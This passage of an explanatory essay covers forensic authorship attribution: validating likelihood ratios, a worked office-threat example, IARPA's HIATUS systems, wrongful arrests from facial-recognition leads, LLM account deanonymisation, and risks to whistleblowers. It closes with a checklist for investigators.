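Even so, the ratios for the two kinds of evidence can't always be multiplied, because a device record may change the relevant population. If a threat came from the suspect's home computer and the suspect is innocent, the writer is probably someone in the same household. The suspect's sister may write more like the suspect than a colleague does, so the language evidence might have a ratio of 20 against colleagues but only 4 against her. If she and the suspect were equally likely to have used the computer, a ratio of 4 gives an 80% probability that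 the suspect wrote the threat, while a ratio of 20 would give 95%.

### Validating a procedure instead of a system

Grant argues that researchers should validate protocols for particular types of case, rather than systems in general or individual experts. A protocol is a written procedure that covers every decision, from choosing the features to wording the conclusion. One protocol might cover emails of 50 to 250 words, and another might cover text messages that only a few people could have sent. Several linguists would test each protocol on texts of known authorship to measure its error rates for that type of case.

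In support, Grant cites Morrison's re-examination of a voice-comparison case, in which the system performed markedly worse under the conditions of the case than in the figures given to the court. Protocols also suit n-gram methods, because researchers can validate the procedure that finds the sequences even though the sequences differ in every case and can't each be validated in advance.

The main drawback is that this would require many protocols, and some cases may never fit any of them. Grant acknowledges that the Barot document, a terrorist's plan, was unusual enough to show the limits of general validation.

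Argamon (2018), in *Computational Forensic Authorship Analysis*, surveys the pitfalls of using computers for this work. Grant highlights several of them:

- A method that did well in research trials may not work on the texts in the case, so the analyst must test it on those texts.
- Features that are easy to count may reveal little about style, and even function words vary with genre.
- An apparently objective analysis depends on many human choices, and each one can let in bias.

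Argamon also writes that there is "no substitute for expertise, experience, and careful human judgment", which is in slight tension with the warning about human choices. A written protocol can reconcile the two, because experts then use their judgement to design the analysis before they know its result.

Mikros proposes using software to screen texts, find patterns and generate hypotheses, while human experts interpret the results in context and make the final assessment. Mikros also recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis, testing methods on the same genre as the case, and modelling how errors carry over from one method to another.

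These are sensible precautions, but the expert who makes the final assessment will already have seen the software's suggestions. The proposal could also let a linguist with no known error rate overrule a program that has one. A linguist who finds that a false assumption has invalidated the program's result should withdraw the result, not replace its likelihood ratio with a personal estimate.

### A defensible procedure, step by step

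Suppose the director of a company with 200 employees receives an anonymous 300-word threat by email. The police suspect an employee called Nadia and have 4,000 words of her work emails.

Grant recommends that a case manager deal with the police and decide whether an analysis is possible. The manager asks who can show that the list of possible writers is complete, whether one person wrote the threat, and whether the known texts are suitable for comparison. In this case, network records show that the email came from inside the office. The threat reads like one person's work, and nothing suggests that an AI wrote it.

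The manager then sets two hypotheses. The prosecution's hypothesis is that Nadia chose the words of the threat, and the defence's is that another employee did. The final report will have to state that neither hypothesis covers a threat written by AI.

The manager then recruits an analyst to run the software and a linguist to read the texts, and the two work separately. Neither learns which side is paying, what other evidence exists, or that Nadia has quarrelled with the director. The linguist reads Nadia's emails and some by her colleagues, lists habits that are consistent in hers but rare in theirs, and finalizes the list before seeing the threat.

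The relevant population is the company's other employees. The manager obtains 4,000 words of work email and one 300-word written complaint from each of 120 of them. A complaint is closer to a threat than a routine email is. The manager divides these people into three groups of 40, one to provide reference texts, one to set the fusion weights and one to test the result.

The team chooses its methods and settings before anyone analyses the threat. It will mask the topic words, run LambdaG and the impostors method, and fuse their scores. It will decline the case if the fused system's Cllr in the test is above 0.8. Both methods are in Nini's free software, and the manager will share the texts with any defence expert.

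The analyst now validates the system under conditions similar to the case. Comparing each complaint in the test group with everyone's emails gives 40 same-writer pairs and 1,560 different-writer pairs. Suppose the fused Cllr is 0.66, which is weak but good enough to continue. The analyst can also hold back 300 words of Nadia's emails and check whether the system attributes them to her, although matching emails to emails is easier than matching a threat to emails.

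The analyst runs the system on the threat only after that. Suppose LambdaG gives a calibrated ratio of 12 (natural logarithm 2.5) and the impostors method gives 7.4 (natural logarithm 2.0). If the fusion weights are 0.8 and 0.4 and b is zero, the fused logarithm is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.8, a ratio of about 16. Multiplying the two ratios would have given about 90.

The report gives a single ratio of 16. It also shows that 13 of the 40 same-writer pairs in the test and 16 of the 1,560 different-writer pairs, or about 1%, scored at least as high as Nadia. If that 1% rate holds, about two of the other 199 employees would also score that high. If all 200 employees were equally likely to have written the threat before the comparison, a ratio of 16 means the probability that Nadia wrote it is about 7%.

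The report should also state that the data came from complaints and that the ratio could be misleading if somebody imitated Nadia. If a second run using only her own department gives a ratio of 9, the report should include that too. The linguist lists which of Nadia's habits appear in the threat and which don't, but the ratio stays at 16 because nobody has measured the linguist's error rate on such texts.

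The team should decline if only ten colleagues provide texts, if the threat is mostly copied from a film, or if the system fails the test. Grant worries about declining too readily. He might now turn down a case like Barot's, and is unsure whether that would be better than openly offering imperfect evidence. If the team does decline, the manager should give the police written reasons. Otherwise the police could take the same texts to a less careful expert without the defence finding out.

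## Is a result too weak for trial good enough for an investigation?

An authorship result that is too weak for a trial can still help police decide whom to check first, as long as they can quickly find out if it is wrong. Investigations often start with very little evidence. For example, the anonymous tip that linked J. K. Rowling to *The Cuckoo's Calling* was worth testing even though it proved nothing.

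In the invented case of the office threat, a likelihood ratio of 16 meant only a 7% probability that Nadia wrote it. That is still about 15 times the probability for an employee picked at random, so if police have to go through 200 sets of login records by hand, it makes sense to start with hers. Ignoring weak leads is also risky, because whoever sent the threat may act on it.

### HIATUS and the value of a ranking

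American intelligence agencies have funded research on systems that could supply such leads. Their research agency, IARPA, began a programme called HIATUS in late 2022 and planned to run it until about mid-2026. According to IARPA's *HIATUS*, the programme's purposes include fighting malicious information campaigns and identifying counterintelligence risks. The programme also funds tools that hide a writer's identity, and testers run these against the attribution systems on texts that the developers have not seen.

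*Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes one HIATUS-funded system, SADIRI-v2. It searches a large collection for another text by the person who wrote a questioned text, always in a different genre and on a different topic. One language model picks the 100 closest texts, and a second compares each directly with the questioned text and ranks them. The table shows how often SADIRI-v2 and an older system, LUAR, placed a text by the right person in the top eight.

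| | Long texts (median 581 words) | Medium texts (median 206 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the collection | 31,000 to 34,000 | about 7,400 |
| LUAR | 7% | 18% |
| SADIRI-v2 | 48% | 68% |

Suppose police run 100 such searches on long texts and look into the writers of all eight texts each time. If each of the eight has a different writer, they will look into 800 people and find the right one 48 times, so 94% of their leads will be wrong. That is a good result if police only check login records, but searching 800 people's homes to find the right person 48 times would be terrible.

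The system would probably do worse in real searches, because in the test the right writer was always in the collection. The texts it had to find were also written for the programme, while the rest came from the web. If commissioned texts resemble each other, they would have been easier to find.

*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* reports that another HIATUS-funded system put the right author in the top eight 72% of the time on average. LUAR scored 42% in that test, so the test was probably much easier than SADIRI-v2's, and the 72% doesn't show that this system is better. Both papers report laboratory results, and neither describes an agency using its system in an investigation.

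Whether police should act on a ranking therefore depends on what they do next. They must be able to test the lead with evidence other than the writing, such as account records. The test should clear an innocent person easily, ideally before they learn they were suspected. The file must also record that a program produced the name, or a later reader may think a witness did.

### Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition leads

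Facial recognition is the closest documented parallel, because police departments often have rules that treat a match only as a lead. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the fraudster to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition and sent back Williams's name.

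The investigator told police in one county that software had produced the name but did not say who had used it or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike, and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. They never checked whether she could have been in Maryland, though her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. She lost her job because of the arrest.

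By April 2026, Yu and Wessler had counted fourteen such wrongful arrests in the United States. In at least seven, police had put the person the software chose in a photo line-up, and a witness had picked that person. The software had chosen somebody who resembled the offender, so a witness who remembered the offender was likely to choose the same face. Police could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. A linguist who agrees with an authorship program's choice of suspect can mislead police in the same way.

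Telling officers that a match is only a lead has not prevented these arrests. Under an Orlando police policy quoted by Right on Crime, a match is neither a positive identification nor probable cause for arrest. Orlando police still arrested Beau Burgess in 2025, after a search turned up a decades-old mugshot and a hotel employee picked him from a line-up. A Washington Post investigation excerpted in the AI Incident Database found that officers had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own departments' policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Some defendants never knew that facial recognition had contributed to their arrest, according to the database's notes on the investigation.

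A defendant who doesn't know where the lead came from can't point out that the line-up repeated the software's choice, or ask who else was on the list of matches. A mistaken lead can also harm someone long before a trial. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. Publicity can do similar damage without an arrest, as Donald Foster's article about Steven Hatfill showed.

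Stricter rules may help. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial-recognition lead and a photo line-up. OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023, though the drop doesn't show that the remaining searches are more accurate.

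A federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that police may not arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the ruling let Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had wrongly arrested for cheque fraud, continue his lawsuit against a detective. This is an early ruling by one trial judge, but its reasoning would also apply to a program that names the writer of a threat.

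Supporters of facial recognition can fairly reply that fourteen arrests are little evidence of how often its leads are wrong, because nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many leads police followed, including those that solved crimes. The count also leaves out Osorio. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure, at least nine by March 2026, and describes such errors as "as much human as machine". The human part of these errors is a reason to expect the same mistakes with authorship leads, because the same detectives would be following them.

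### Where the parallel fails

A false authorship lead can be harder to disprove than a false face match. Williams could show she was in Oklahoma while somebody else was in a Maryland bank, but an alibi rarely clears a person accused of sending an email, because they could have sent it from anywhere. Detectives can also see that a suspect is much taller than the person in a photograph, but few could tell from reading a threat that the suspect didn't write it.

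Unlike an unsigned paper letter, an online message often leaves login records, which police may be able to check without approaching the suspect.

The parallel is also weak when other evidence has narrowed the suspects to a short list. If only four people could have used a computer, comparing their writing with a threat sent from it avoids most of the base-rate problem of a large search. Asking a language model to name a writer from memory is much more like searching a database of faces.

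The Villemin case in France shows how an investigative analysis can become part of the case against someone. Police arrested the murdered boy's great-aunt and her husband in 2017 after handwriting and linguistic analysis, and the couple went free that year on procedural grounds. According to The Dial's *Can a Comma Solve a Crime?*, OrphAnalytics's 2020 report pointed to the great-aunt, and part of it leaked to the press, so the public heard the accusation before any trial had tested it.

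The news aggregator Particle News reports that she was later placed under formal investigation and that a court order cited stylometric studies from 2021 to 2023 to support the claim that she wrote several of the letters. Her lawyers have appealed and criticise the stylometry. If the analysts knew whom the police had arrested in 2017, their agreement with the earlier experts is weaker evidence than it looks.

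### Linking accounts by what people reveal

Anonymous writers may reveal their identity through what they say rather than how they say it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a language model with web search try to identify the people behind 338 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. The owners had linked these accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed names and links before the test. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

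Police can test such a lead more easily than a match in style, because it rests on claims about a person's job, city or interests. But they can't count those details again as confirmation. If the model picked out a woman because the account's owner seems to be a nurse in Leeds, learning that she is a nurse in Leeds isn't further evidence that she owns the account.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of wrong names to carry over better to real searches. They also estimate, from a test on Reddit histories, that their method would work when matches are extremely rare. Even if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the collection, they calculate, it could identify 9% of those that did, and 90% of the names it gave would be right. The calculation uses this formula:

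precision = πT ÷ [πT + πM + (1 − π)F]

Precision is the share of the names given by the system that are right, and π is the share of searched accounts that have a match. For accounts with a match, T is how often the system gives the right name and M is how often it gives a wrong one. For accounts without one, F is how often the system gives any name, since any name would be wrong.

With π = 0.0001, T = 9% and M = 1%, precision is 90% only if F is practically zero. The researchers could measure F on only about 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system named nobody for any of them, the true F could be as high as 0.06%, which would cut precision to about 1.5%. An investigator who searched 10,000 accounts might then get six wrong names and probably no right one. The test therefore doesn't show that police could safely search a whole website for one person.

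### Whistleblowers and critics

The same methods can expose people who have broken no law. IARPA says some writers would be in danger if malicious people identified them. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use account linking against dissidents, journalists and activists.

The US government is already trying to identify anonymous critics of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), though through subpoenas rather than by analyzing writing style. Robinson reports in *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (2026) that prosecutors sent at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to platforms such as Bluesky, X and Meta. The ACLU has sued to stop the investigation, calling it retaliation for political speech. The government denies trying to suppress speech and says ICE investigates credible threats. A judge will hear arguments on 6 January, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks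 court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

ICE also buys monitoring software. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) describes a $5.7 million contract, and The Intercept's *ICE Is Paying a Controversial AI Firm* (2026) describes a $15 million contract with ZeroFox. A leaked memo presents ZeroFox's software as a way to protect ICE employees from having their identities published, but one ICE official feared that the agency could use it to find whistleblowers. How the software will work is not public. According to 404 Media, a tool at the US border agency could link people's posts to their Social Security numbers. None of these reports describes a program that compares writing styles.

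Authorship programs could make unmasking harder to challenge. A platform or user can contest a subpoena in court if they know about it, as the ACLU's clients are doing. But an agency that runs public posts through an authorship program may not need to get permission or notify anyone.

An employer looking for a whistleblower doesn't have to convince a court. If the anonymous email at Nadia's company had been a complaint to a regulator, a 7% probability might be enough for the director to deny her a promotion, and she might never learn why.

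Writers have few good defences against attribution. *Keep It Private* (2024) presents a HIATUS-funded method of rewriting text to hide its author, but it covers only two English collections and tests the method only against automatic systems, not human analysts. Rewriting also does little to hide facts. A whistleblower who changes every sentence may still have to describe something that only a few colleagues saw. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them.

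### Before acting on a name

An investigator who receives a name from an authorship program should be able to answer these questions before questioning, searching or publicly identifying anyone:

1. Is the text evidence of a crime? If it is lawful criticism or a protected disclosure, police have no good reason to look for the writer.
2. How many people did the program consider, and could the writer be someone else? The best match among 30,000 texts means much less than the best match among four people who had the password.
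3. How often does the program name an innocent person for texts of this length and kind? If nobody knows, the name deserves no more trust than an anonymous tip.
4. What would clear this person, and can police check it first? They should look at existing login records or work schedules before they consider a search.
5. Is the supporting evidence independent of the text? A similar style, or a personal detail that the program has already used, is not.
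6. Will the judge who considers a warrant, and later the defence, learn that a program produced the name? The file should also list every other name the program gave.
7. What finding would make the investigators drop this suspect? They should write it down before they start checking, because it is easy to explain away a poor fit once they have a name.
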